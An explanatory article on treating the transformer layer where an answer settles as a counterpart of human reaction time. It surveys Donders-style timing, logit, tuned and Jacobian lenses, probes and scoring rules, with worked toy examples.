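# The layer at which a transformer reaches its answer, as a measure of processing time

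## What does it mean for a transformer to reach its answer at a certain layer?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers and then predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can also read off a provisional prediction partway up the stack, and the model's final answer is often already the top prediction well before the last layer. Some researchers treat the layer at which the answer settles as a counterpart of human reaction time. In a 40-layer model, they would count an answer that settles at layer 10 as quick and one that settles at layer 35 as slow.

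### Why psychologists time responses

Thinking takes time, and that time can be measured even when nothing else about the thought is visible. In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders turned this into a method. The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes the tasks that he and his student De Jaager used. In the simple task, a person presses a button when a light comes on. In the go/no-go task, there are two lights and one button, and the person presses only for the target light. In the choice task, each light has its own button. All three tasks involve seeing a light and moving a finger, but the go/no-go task also requires telling the lights apart, and the choice task requires both telling them apart and choosing a button. Donders subtracted the simple-task time from the go/no-go time to get the time for telling the lights apart, and the go/no-go time from the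 choice time to get the time for choosing a button.

*Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System*, an early account of the results, reports that people took 0.154 seconds longer to signal with the right hand for a red light and the left hand for a white one than people take just to react to a light. The extra time includes both telling the colors apart and choosing a hand. When people had to repeat a spoken vowel, not knowing which vowel was coming added 0.056 seconds with two possible vowels and 0.086 seconds with five.

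The subtraction works only if the longer task is the shorter one with a single process inserted. *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* states this assumption explicitly. If having to choose also changes how a person looks at the lights, the difference in time reflects both the choice and the change in looking. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) criticizes the method, but even it calls the idea a central tenet of cognitive neuroscience.

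Later models still assume that a reaction time is a sum. Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022), in *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, write it as RT = Te + Td + Tr, where Te is the time to take in the stimulus, Td the time to decide and Tr the time to carry out the response. In the drift diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up during Td until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. Evidence builds up more slowly for a hard item than for an easy one, so responses are slower and more variable. People who are told to hurry lower their threshold, so they decide on less evidence and make more mistakes. A slow response can therefore come from a hard item or from a careful person with a high threshold.

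Total reaction time can also hide opposite effects on its parts. Weindel, Borst and van Maanen (2025), in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, recorded the brain activity of 26 people who judged which of two striped patches had the stronger contrast. When the researchers raised the contrast of both patches and kept the difference between them constant, people took in the patches faster but needed longer to decide between them. Anyone using a layer number as a stand-in for reaction time therefore has to specify which part they mean. The decision part is the natural candidate, since a language model makes no physical movement to respond.

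One standard way to make an item harder is to give it a tempting wrong answer. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, had 100 students name the colours of 100 printed items. They took 63.3 seconds on average when the items were solid squares, and 110.3 seconds when the items were words that named a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. That is 74 percent longer, or nearly half a second extra per item. When another 70 students read the words aloud and ignored the ink, the conflicting colours added only 2.3 seconds per hundred words, a difference that Stroop did not consider reliable. Reading a word is the stronger habit, so it interferes with naming a colour much more than naming a colour interferes with reading.

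Stroop's review of earlier work mentions a 1921 experiment by Kline on interference between learned associations, which included states and their capitals. Researchers now test language models on much the same material.

### The forward pass

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through the layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones, and a multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately.

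A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds its own output to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + output of layer ℓ

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the current token, and by the final layer it has to contain a prediction of the next one.

The last step is the unembedding. The model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

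p = softmax( norm(h(L)) · W )

Here L is the number of layers and W is the unembedding matrix. The result is the next-token distribution, and computing it once from the input is called a forward pass. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 numbers, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and there are 48 layers. To write more than one token, the model appends each new token to the input and runs again.

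An ordinary transformer runs every token through every layer. GPT-2 uses the same 48 layers to fill the blank after "Paris is the capital of" as it does to fill the blank at the end of a riddle. The Poggio Lab at MIT points out that adding layers increases the computation in every forward pass, for easy and hard problems alike. A person who has the answer can stop thinking and speak, but an ordinary transformer can't stop early, so the length of its forward pass is useless as a reaction time.

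### Layers in place of seconds

The layer at which a transformer's answer stops changing can differ from one question to the next. Layer 12 cannot start on a token until layer 11 has finished with it, so a later layer is literally later in the processing of that token. The layer at which the answer stops changing might therefore be analogous to elapsed time in a reaction-time experiment. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) describe this intuition in terms of effort, since getting from an input to an output can involve different amounts of computation even though the number of layers is fixed. On this reading, a model that is already confident of the right answer in its early layers has needed little effort.

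Researchers usually find the layer at which a transformer reaches its answer with the logit lens, which reads a prediction from a middle layer by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to that layer's vector, as if the model stopped there. "Answer depth" is a convenient general name for the layer, or the fraction of the way through the layers, at which an answer counts as reached under a stated rule.

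Suppose a model with 40 layers is asked "What is the capital of Illinois?" At the position where the answer is due, the logit lens produces little that makes sense in the lowest layers, perhaps stray word fragments. By layer 12 the top candidates are mostly place names. At layer 18 the leading candidate is "Chicago", by far the largest city in the state. "Springfield" gains over the next few layers, overtakes "Chicago" at layer 27 and stays ahead, with the gap widening over the remaining 13 layers. The model outputs "Springfield", which doesn't show that "Chicago" led earlier. The answer depth is 27, or about 0.68 of the stack. If the question were about France, with "Marseille" as the wrong answer, "Paris" might lead from the first layers and the answer depth would be close to zero.

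These layer numbers are made up, but Hu and colleagues found the same general pattern in OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, on questions about capitals where the wrong answer is the biggest city. Saying that Chicago "leads" at layer 18 is imprecise, because the lens is only an approximation, as Lincroft and colleagues warn. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

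In 2020, a pseudonymous blogger introduced the logit lens by applying GPT-2's unembedding to its middle layers, and found that the resulting guesses often made sense and drifted towards the final prediction. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, defined "prediction depth", roughly the number of layers after which a network's final prediction no longer changes. They studied image classifiers, none of them transformers, and did not consider human reaction times. Engineers had meanwhile been building "early exit" systems, which save computation on easy inputs by stopping at a middle layer. The comparison with human thinking came in 2024 with Hu and Franke's *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, which applied the logit lens to cognitive reflection tasks, puzzles with an intuitive wrong answer. The results suggested that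 the intuitive answer scores higher than the correct one in early layers, even when the model ends up with the correct one. In 2025, Hu, Lepori and Franke extended the comparison to 20 open models and human data that included response times, typing patterns and mouse movements.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who compares layers with reaction times may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can provide very little support for the others.

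The most modest claim is that harder items settle at later layers. This claim is only about models, so testing it doesn't require timing people. Baldock and colleagues offer evidence of this kind. In one of their networks, the images whose class was settled at the input were visually typical, while those not settled until the last layer were mislabelled or confusing to look at. But models may find different things difficult than people do. The capital of a small country that rarely comes up in the training text may be hard for a model and trivial for anyone who lives there.

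A different claim is that the order of the layers matches the order of stages in human processing. The usual evidence comes from reading. Hu and colleagues cite Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), who found that predictions from earlier layers correspond more closely to fast human measures, such as how long the eye rests on a word, and predictions from later layers to slower ones, such as the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. This pattern could hold even if every word settled at the same layer, such as layer 20.

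The claim that Chicago comes before Springfield is a coarser version of the same claim about order. Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people have a quick intuitive answer and a slower considered one, and the layers would go through them in that sequence. Hu and colleagues make no finer claim. They compare summaries of the whole run through the layers, and say they do not aim to link particular slices of a forward pass to particular slices of human processing.

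The claim closest to Donders's use of reaction times is that items that take people longer also take models more layers. Researchers test it by correlating the layer at which a model reaches its answer to each item with human response time. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a strong correlation for a 24-layer vision transformer on a task of picking the odd one out among views of objects. For each trial, the researchers found the "solution layer", the earliest layer from which the model's choice stayed correct. It correlated with human reaction time at r = 0.796, and each additional layer corresponded to about 31 milliseconds more human time. This correlation needs some care because it is based on averages over groups of trials (19 groups, judging by the reported statistics), and averaging removes much of the noise that makes single trials hard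 to predict.

In reading research, the claim about items and the claim about stages are particularly easy to confuse because both involve layers and reading times. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) clearly distinguishes them. Earlier studies picked one layer for a whole dataset, or compared two layers, and tested how well the predictions read from those layers fit the reading times. This gives some evidence about which layers resemble which human measures. *The Depth of a Prediction* gives each word its own depth, based on where in the stack its probability changes, and tests whether this depth carries information about reading effort beyond how surprising the word is at the final layer.

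The last condition matters because a model's final output already predicts a good deal about human effort. People read improbable words more slowly, for example. If the items that settle late were simply those on which the model ends up unsure, the layers would add nothing to what the output already shows. Even a correlation that survives this check can arise when people and models process the items quite differently. An obscure capital or a blurred photograph may slow a person down and make a model reach its answer at a later layer for unrelated reasons. Hu and colleagues say only that their evidence suggests similar properties of an input may help or hinder processing in both people and models.

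## How can an answer be read from a middle layer?

A middle layer outputs a vector of several thousand numbers, so reading an answer such as "Springfield" from it requires a rule for turning the numbers into words. Researchers use several such rules, and in a small model the choice between two of them can change how early correct predictions appear by as much as a third of the model's layers.

### The logit lens

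The logit lens applies the model's own output formula to h(ℓ), the vector after layer ℓ:

p(ℓ) = softmax( norm(h(ℓ)) · W )

This makes some sense because the final vector still contains the earlier one:

h(L) = h(ℓ) + output of layer ℓ+1 + … + output of layer L

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. The lens gives a good idea of the final prediction if the later layers add little, or if what they add doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

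A toy model with two-number vectors and three candidate tokens shows the arithmetic. Its unembedding W assigns (2, 0) to "Springfield", (0, 2) to "Chicago" and (0, 0) to "the". The normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, as many current models do. A token's score is the first number of its vector times the first number of the normalised vector, plus the product of their second numbers.

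Suppose the vector after layer 18 is (1, 7). The mean of the squares, 1 and 49, is 25, and its square root is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the normalised vector (0.2, 1.4). The scores are 0.4 for "Springfield", 2.8 for "Chicago" and 0 for "the". Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 1.49, 16.44 and 1, and divides each result by their total. Over the next twelve layers, the model adds (16, 0) to the original vector.

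| | Layer 18 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 7) | (17, 7) |
| Normalised vector | (0.2, 1.4) | (1.31, 0.54) |
| "Springfield" | 7.9% | 77.6% |
| "Chicago" | 86.8% | 16.7% |
| "the" | 5.3% | 5.7% |

The second number is still 7 at layer 30, and no layer removed "Chicago" from the vector. The probability of "Chicago" fell because the first number grew larger than the second. A drop in a token's probability under the logit lens therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a layer removed the token.

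The lens is less dependable on real models. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two models from 2022, its top guess is often the input token in more than half the layers. After "The capital of Illinois is", for example, that guess would be "is". An answer depth measured this way would be late regardless of what the lower layers were doing. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in a modified version that keeps the model's last layer.

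A lens can also produce sensible words and still be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions in a text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's real output. An unbiased lens could be wrong at single positions, but its averages would match the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages were 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters are only 0.0068 bits apart.

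If the lens inflates "Chicago" and deflates "Springfield" in every context until the last few layers, "Chicago" will lead in the middle layers even on prompts that have nothing to do with Illinois. The layer at which "Springfield" overtakes it, and any timing based on that layer, will then depend partly on the lens.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows how to check for this. The researchers connected language models to images and read individual patches of a picture through the logit lens. In one model, "dog" ranked above "cat" on the cat's own patches until about layer 45, even in pictures with no dog. Testing only pictures of dogs would have suggested that the model recognised them very early. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of cat patches on which "dog" ranked above "cat" from the share of dog patches on which it did. The logit lens was weak and unstable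 by that measure before about layer 50. The equivalent check for capitals would be to read "Chicago" and "Springfield" on questions where neither is the answer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The later layers' outputs aren't zero on average, so setting them to zero removes a constant that the unembedding may rely on. The model also represents information differently at different depths. In Pythia 12B, the patterns of variation in the vectors become less alike the further apart two layers are, and a few dimensions with very large values appear partway up. The tuned lens has a correction for each problem:

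p(ℓ) = softmax( norm( A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) ) · W )

The vector b(ℓ) stands in for the missing constant, and the matrix A(ℓ) translates from the format of layer ℓ into that of the final layer. To fit them, researchers freeze the model, run ordinary text through it and adjust A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output and not the true next word, training does not reward the lens for predicting the next word better than the model does. Belrose and colleagues report that this lens is much less biased than the logit lens and predicts better at every depth, in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

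If A swaps the two numbers at layer 18 of the toy model, the vector (1, 7) becomes (7, 1), and the reading changes to 86.8 percent for "Springfield" and 7.9 percent for "Chicago", though the model itself is unchanged. Training would produce this swap only if a large second number at layer 18 usually led to the kind of output that a large first number produces at the end. If training did produce it, the answer would first appear at layer 18 with the tuned lens and at some later layer with the logit lens.

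*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives figures for how large the shift can be. Balogh applied both lenses to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, and checked how often each lens's top guess matched the actual next token in 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Layer | Logit lens correct | Tuned lens correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
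| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens is about as accurate at layer 2 as the logit lens is at layer 6. Near the output, the gap shrinks to roughly one layer, with the tuned lens at layer 9 matching the logit lens at layer 10. Subtracting a fixed number of layers therefore won't convert the layer where one lens shows the answer into the layer where the other does. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) also reports that, in a custom-built model, the tuned lens reveals the computation behind a completion several layers before the logit lens does.

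Balogh's percentages are averages, so they don't show that any particular token moved by four layers. They also measure accuracy against the text, so the table leaves out the answer depth of wrong predictions, which GPT-2 Small makes for 61 percent of these tokens. The results also depend on how one defines "reached". Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer for 47 percent of tokens, but at the last layer for only 39 percent. For about one token in twelve, then, the correct token ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last.

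The tuned lens's earlier date isn't necessarily the better one, because the lens may do more than remove an obstacle to reading the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. In the first third of the layers, the matrix A did almost nothing, and removing b made the tuned lens's readings nearly identical to the logit lens's. Since b is the same for every input, the tuned lens's advantage in those layers came from a constant guess. Such a guess is right whenever a common word happens to come next, so items with common answers would seem to settle very early. Balogh's table can't show how much of the tuned lens's lead in the lowest layers of GPT-2 Small comes from this kind of guess.

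In higher layers, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer without first showing the intermediate steps. For one test prompt, the answer is "red", which the model reaches by way of Mars, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent of the way up the stack, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues think that the lens detects early signs of what kind of word is due and then outputs the most likely word of that kind. If so, an early "red" may mean that the model represents the need for a colour well before it has computed which planet the question is about. The layer where "red" first appears would then be a poor counterpart to the moment a person reaches a decision.

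### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction. Their Jacobian lens translates a middle vector according to the effect that it has on later layers, with no training to match the output. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, it records how much each number in the final vector moves when someone slightly nudges each number in the vector at layer ℓ. The researchers compute it for the same position and for every later position in the text, and average the results over positions and over a thousand prompts:

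J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L) / ∂h(ℓ)

p(ℓ) = softmax( norm( J(ℓ) h(ℓ) ) · W )

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a successor by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, which also applies one matrix per layer but estimates it differently.

The Jacobian lens shows some things at earlier layers than the logit lens does, but these are mostly steps on the way to an answer. On the Mars prompt, it shows "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produces only fragments such as "vah" below 58 percent of the model's depth. On a mental-arithmetic prompt, both lenses show "nine" and then the answer, "seven", and the Jacobian lens also shows "arithmetic" and "math" in lower layers. Across six sets of prompts with a known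 unspoken step, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than either of the other lenses. Gurnee and colleagues built these sets so that the step would differ from the output, which is the situation their lens is designed for.

The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. Through most of the network, its readings are further from the final output than those of the uncorrected logit lens. This is expected because the average includes effects on later positions, so a word can rank highly because the model may use it several tokens from now. There is therefore little reason to expect this lens to give an earlier or better estimate of the layer at which the model reaches its answer.

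The Jacobian lens's advantage in early layers also doesn't carry over to every model. In the dog-and-cat test, it could distinguish the two animals at the first layer of the model where the logit lens needed about 50 layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* repeated the test on three Qwen models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and found that the Jacobian lens showed no early signal and the logit lens did better in the late layers.

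### Probes

A lens uses the model's own unembedding. A probe is a separate classifier, which researchers build from examples with known labels. For a linear probe, they collect the vectors at layer ℓ for, say, a thousand questions, together with the answer to each, and fit a matrix V and a constant c:

p(ℓ) = softmax( h(ℓ) · V + c )

The logit lens is close to a linear probe that uses the unembedding as V, with no fitting. Fitting V separately at every layer lets the probe find an answer in whatever direction that layer stores it, but this takes a lot of data when there are tens of thousands of possible answers. Belrose and colleagues found that training a whole new unembedding for a layer took many more steps than training their small correction, and often gave worse predictions.

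A k-nearest-neighbour probe needs no fitting. The researcher stores the vectors that a set of training items produce at layer ℓ. For a new item, the probe finds the k stored vectors closest to the item's own vector at that layer and returns their most common label. If k is 5 and the neighbours are labelled cat, cat, dog, cat and fox, the probe returns "cat". Baldock and colleagues used such probes to find the prediction depth of images. The method suits an image classifier with ten or a hundred classes better than a language model, where most of the vocabulary would have few or no stored examples. A related method stores only the average vector, or centroid, for each answer and picks the nearest. Engineers train similar readouts for early-exit systems.

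A probe's training labels determine what it detects. Researchers usually train probes on the correct answers, so a probe may find "Springfield" at layer 20 of a model that then outputs "Chicago". It would be odd to say that this model reached its answer at layer 20. A probe trained on the model's own outputs, such as the tuned lens, avoids this problem.

A probe's accuracy can also come partly from the probe itself rather than from the layer it reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one safeguard, the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. If a probe scores 90 percent on the real labels and 85 percent on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from its capacity to memorise. More flexible probes are more prone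 to this, so Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest one that works. Even a simple probe can rely on a correlated property. For example, a classifier trained to detect parts of speech may be detecting word frequency instead.

### Readable information and used information

These weaknesses bias answer depth in opposite directions. A lens that can't decode a layer's format misses an answer that is already there, so it places the answer too late. A trained probe can place the answer too early, because it can find information the model never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer depends on. To find out which error has occurred, researchers have to change the vector at that layer, run the remaining layers and see what happens to the output, because more readings of the same vector won't reveal it.

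One way is to delete the information. In amnesic probing, a researcher takes the direction w that a probe has found and removes whatever part of the vector lies along it:

h′ = h − ( (h · w) / (w · w) ) w

In the toy model, deleting the "Chicago" direction turns (1, 7) into (1, 0). If the later layers still add (16, 0), the vector at layer 30 is (17, 0), and the probability of "Springfield" rises from 77.6 to 89.4 percent. "Chicago" was easy to read at layer 18, but the model didn't need it to reach "Springfield". In a real model, later layers might use the second number to compute what to add, and deleting it would then damage the answer. As Barez and colleagues point out, an unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, and a deletion can miss part of its target or damage something else.

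Another method, called activation patching, replaces a vector in one run of the model with a vector from another run. Lincroft and colleagues ran a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completed with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completed with "Rome". They then reran the Colosseum prompt, but at layer 20 they replaced one vector with the vector from the word "Tower" in the other prompt. The output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the vector they moved, so the top-ranked word alone didn't show that the vector could change the answer to "Paris".

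Replacing a whole vector doesn't reliably show at which layer the model reaches its answer. If a researcher overwrote "Illinois" with "France" at the first layer, the model would presumably also answer "Paris", because the question had changed. The test has to change the answer without changing the question. Gurnee and colleagues do something close to this by exchanging only two directions. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the reply. They moved the "Soccer" part of the vector to the "Rugby" direction, left the rest as it was, and the model answered "Rugby".

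They also used such exchanges to compare two parts of a concept's vector. The first part, made up of the 16 Jacobian-lens directions that best matched the concept, accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. Exchanging it moved the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Exchanging the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent. A probe trained on the larger part might identify the concept very reliably from information that has almost no influence on which word the model outputs.

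## How is the layer of the answer turned into a number like a reaction time?

A lens or probe gives a prediction at every layer, so a 40-layer model yields 40 predictions for one question. A reaction time is a single number, so researchers need a rule that reduces the series to one score. Different rules can give very different scores for the same series.

### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues defined one of the simplest rules, prediction depth, for image classifiers. They get each layer's guess from a k-nearest-neighbour probe, with k set to 30, and place probes at the input, at points throughout the network and after the final softmax. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the guess and all later guesses match the class the network finally outputs.

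Suppose the guesses from the input (layer 0) to layer 6 are dog, cat, cat, fox, cat, cat and cat, and the network outputs "cat". "Cat" first appears at layer 1, but the guess changes to "fox" at layer 3 and stays "cat" only from layer 4 on, so the prediction depth is 4. If all seven guesses were "cat", the depth would be 0. Baldock and colleagues assign no depth when even the last probe disagrees with the network, which happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

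In a test on one network, the probes were about equally accurate with 3, 10 or 30 neighbours. The placement of the probes matters more, because they are less accurate just after a ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero, than just before it. Baldock and colleagues read the vectors before the ReLU. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they took one reading per block of layers, so one step of prediction depth covers more than one layer.

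### Scores from the log-odds

Hu and colleagues compare only two tokens, the correct answer and a named wrong one. At each layer, they use the logit lens to compute the log-odds of the answer:

log-odds(ℓ) = log p(correct, ℓ) − log p(wrong, ℓ)

For the capital of Illinois, the log-odds are positive when "Springfield" is more probable than "Chicago" and negative when it is less probable. The logarithm is natural, so log-odds of 3.0 mean that "Springfield" is about 20 times as probable as "Chicago". The two probabilities could be 60 percent and 3 percent, or they could be 0.002 percent and 0.0001 percent, with other words far more probable than either.

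Here is a made-up series for a model with eight layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Change from previous layer | | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |

Hu and colleagues' rules give these scores:

| Score | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Earliest layer from which the log-odds stay at or above zero | 6 |
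| Change of mind | Rise from the lowest log-odds to zero, or to the final log-odds if those are negative | 2.0 |
| Layer of steepest change | Largest rise between neighbouring layers | From 4 to 5 |
| Positive area | Sum of the log-odds above zero | 5.4 |
| Negative area | Sum of the log-odds below zero, without the minus sign | 4.2 |

All of these are dynamic measures, which summarise the change across layers. The static measures are single readings, such as 3.0 at the last layer or −2.0 at the midpoint.

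"Springfield" first leads at layer 1, but only by 0.1, and the lens often produces little that makes sense so low in the stack. Time to decision ignores this early lead because "Chicago" overtakes it at layer 2. The formula that Hu and colleagues print for time to decision, however, doesn't give 6:

TTD = max{ ℓ* : log-odds(ℓ) ≥ 0 for every ℓ ≥ ℓ* }

Layers 6, 7 and 8 all meet the condition, so the formula returns the maximum, 8. Whenever the model ends up preferring the correct answer, the last layer meets the condition, so the formula returns the last layer. When the model never prefers the correct answer, Hu and colleagues assign the last layer anyway. Taken literally, the formula would therefore give practically every item the same score. But they describe the score as the point where the model "begins consistently preferring the correct answer", which is the minimum. They also report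 different average times for different kinds of items, which the printed formula could not produce, so they presumably computed the minimum.

The formula for change of mind starts from m, the lowest log-odds at any layer:

CoM = 0 if m ≥ 0

CoM = min(0, final log-odds) − m if m < 0

In the example, this is 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0. Hu and colleagues describe the score as growing with the difference between m and the final log-odds, and that difference would be 5.0 here, but the formula caps the final log-odds at zero. The cap keeps a model that ended up very confident of "Springfield" from getting a high score if "Chicago" had barely led.

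The name "change of mind" describes the score less well when the model's final answer is wrong. If the log-odds fall steadily to −2.0 at the last layer, the score is 0, the same as for a model that prefers "Springfield" throughout. If they fall to −2.0 and then rise to −0.5, the score is 1.5, although the model prefers "Chicago" at both points.

The layer of steepest change can be far from the point where the answer changes. In the example, "Chicago" still leads at layer 5, after the largest rise. Hu and colleagues number the steps from 1 to L−1, so this rise counts as layer 4, although layer 5 produced it. Small differences can also change the score. If the log-odds at layer 7 were 2.0 instead of 1.8, the largest rise would be from layer 6 to 7 and the score would go from 4 to 6, while time to decision would stay at 6. The score makes most sense if a model reaches its answer at one point.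 *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses the logit lens to look for such points.

Each area depends on both how many layers an answer leads for and how large its lead is. One layer with a lead of 3.0 adds as much to the positive area as six layers with a lead of 0.5. In the example, layer 8 contributes more than half of the positive area, so this score partly duplicates information in the final output. Both areas can be large for the same item, as they are here.

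### Other curves and the choice of scale

Hu and colleagues also compute the sum and the steepest change for three curves that don't require a wrong answer. One is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. The other two are the log probability of the correct answer and its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top-ranked token, 1/2 for the second and so on.

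The layer of steepest change can depend on which curve is used. When "Springfield" climbs from rank 1,000 to rank 10, its reciprocal rank rises by only 0.099, but the move from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5. Reciprocal rank will therefore usually rise most steeply when the answer reaches the top or gets close to it. Log probability gives more weight to early gains. A rise in probability from 0.001 percent to 1 percent adds 6.9, while a rise from 10 percent to 90 percent adds only 2.2.

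A further group of scores measures "boosting", meaning how far a layer's own output raises the correct answer. Hu and colleagues apply the lens to the difference between the vectors before and after a layer, which gives a logit c for the correct answer and a logit w for the wrong one. They then compute

S = ( (|c| − |w|) + (c − w) ) / √2

If a layer adds 1.5 to "Springfield" and 0.5 to "Chicago", S is 1.41. If it adds nothing to "Springfield" and takes 1 away from "Chicago", S is 0, although "Springfield" gains 1 on "Chicago" in both cases. The score therefore distinguishes raising the right answer from lowering the wrong one. Hu and colleagues sum the positive and negative values of S separately across layers, and record the layer where S is largest.

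### What a biased lens does to the scores

Belrose and colleagues warn against reading a series of log-odds from the logit lens as a model weighing up evidence, because the lens is biased towards some tokens. Anyone who knew the direction of the bias could expect to profit by betting against the lens, which wouldn't be possible if its readings were sound estimates of the final prediction.

Such a bias affects some scores more than others. Suppose the lens reads the log-odds 0.7 too low at every layer except the last. The corrected series is 0.8, 0.3, −0.5, −1.3, 0.1, 1.2, 2.5, 3.0. Time to decision drops from 6 to 5, change of mind from 2.0 to 1.3, and the negative area from 4.2 to 1.8. The steepest rise is still from layer 4 to 5, because a constant error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next.

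In an analysis of three Llama-2 models, Hu and colleagues also measured the probabilities and ranks of both cities right after the words "The capital", before the state or country appeared in the prompt. These readings give an idea of how much the lens or the model is biased towards one city regardless of the question. They plotted the readings for comparison but left them out of the statistical analysis. For models with a ready-made tuned lens, they found qualitatively similar results with the tuned lens and the logit lens, which makes it less likely that their overall findings are due to the logit lens alone.

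### Settling depth

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, score every token that a model writes while it works through a problem. Most of these tokens have no obvious wrong alternative, so the researchers compare each layer's whole distribution with the final one. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(ℓ) = H( (p(L) + p(ℓ)) / 2 ) − ½ H( p(L) ) − ½ H( p(ℓ) )

H is entropy. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no tokens in common. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Chen and colleagues don't specify the base in the formula, but they report usable results with a threshold of 0.75, so they must be using base 2. With natural logarithms, every token would pass that threshold at the first layer.

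The settling depth is the first layer at which the running minimum of D, its lowest value so far, is no higher than a threshold g. Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5 and call this a strict notion of settling. Five numbers show that it isn't:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the final layer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Running minimum | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

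The settling depth is 2, even though the divergence is back above 0.5 at layers 3 and 4. A running minimum can't rise, so using it gives the same result as taking the first layer where the divergence is at or below 0.5. A strict rule would take the earliest layer from which the divergence stays at or below 0.5, which is layer 5. Prediction depth and time to decision both require such lasting agreement. The two rules give the same layer if the divergence never goes back above the threshold after first reaching it.

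A threshold of 0.5 is also fairly lenient. Suppose the model's final output is 80 percent "Springfield" and 20 percent "Chicago", and an earlier layer has these the other way round. The average of the two distributions is 50–50, with an entropy of 1, and each distribution has an entropy of 0.72, so D is 0.28. The earlier layer counts as settled even though "Chicago" is its top prediction. A layer can also have the same top prediction as the final output and not count as settled. If the final output is 100 percent "Springfield", a layer that gives it 10 percent and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of tokens has a D of 0.76. Settling depth therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as on which token is most probable.

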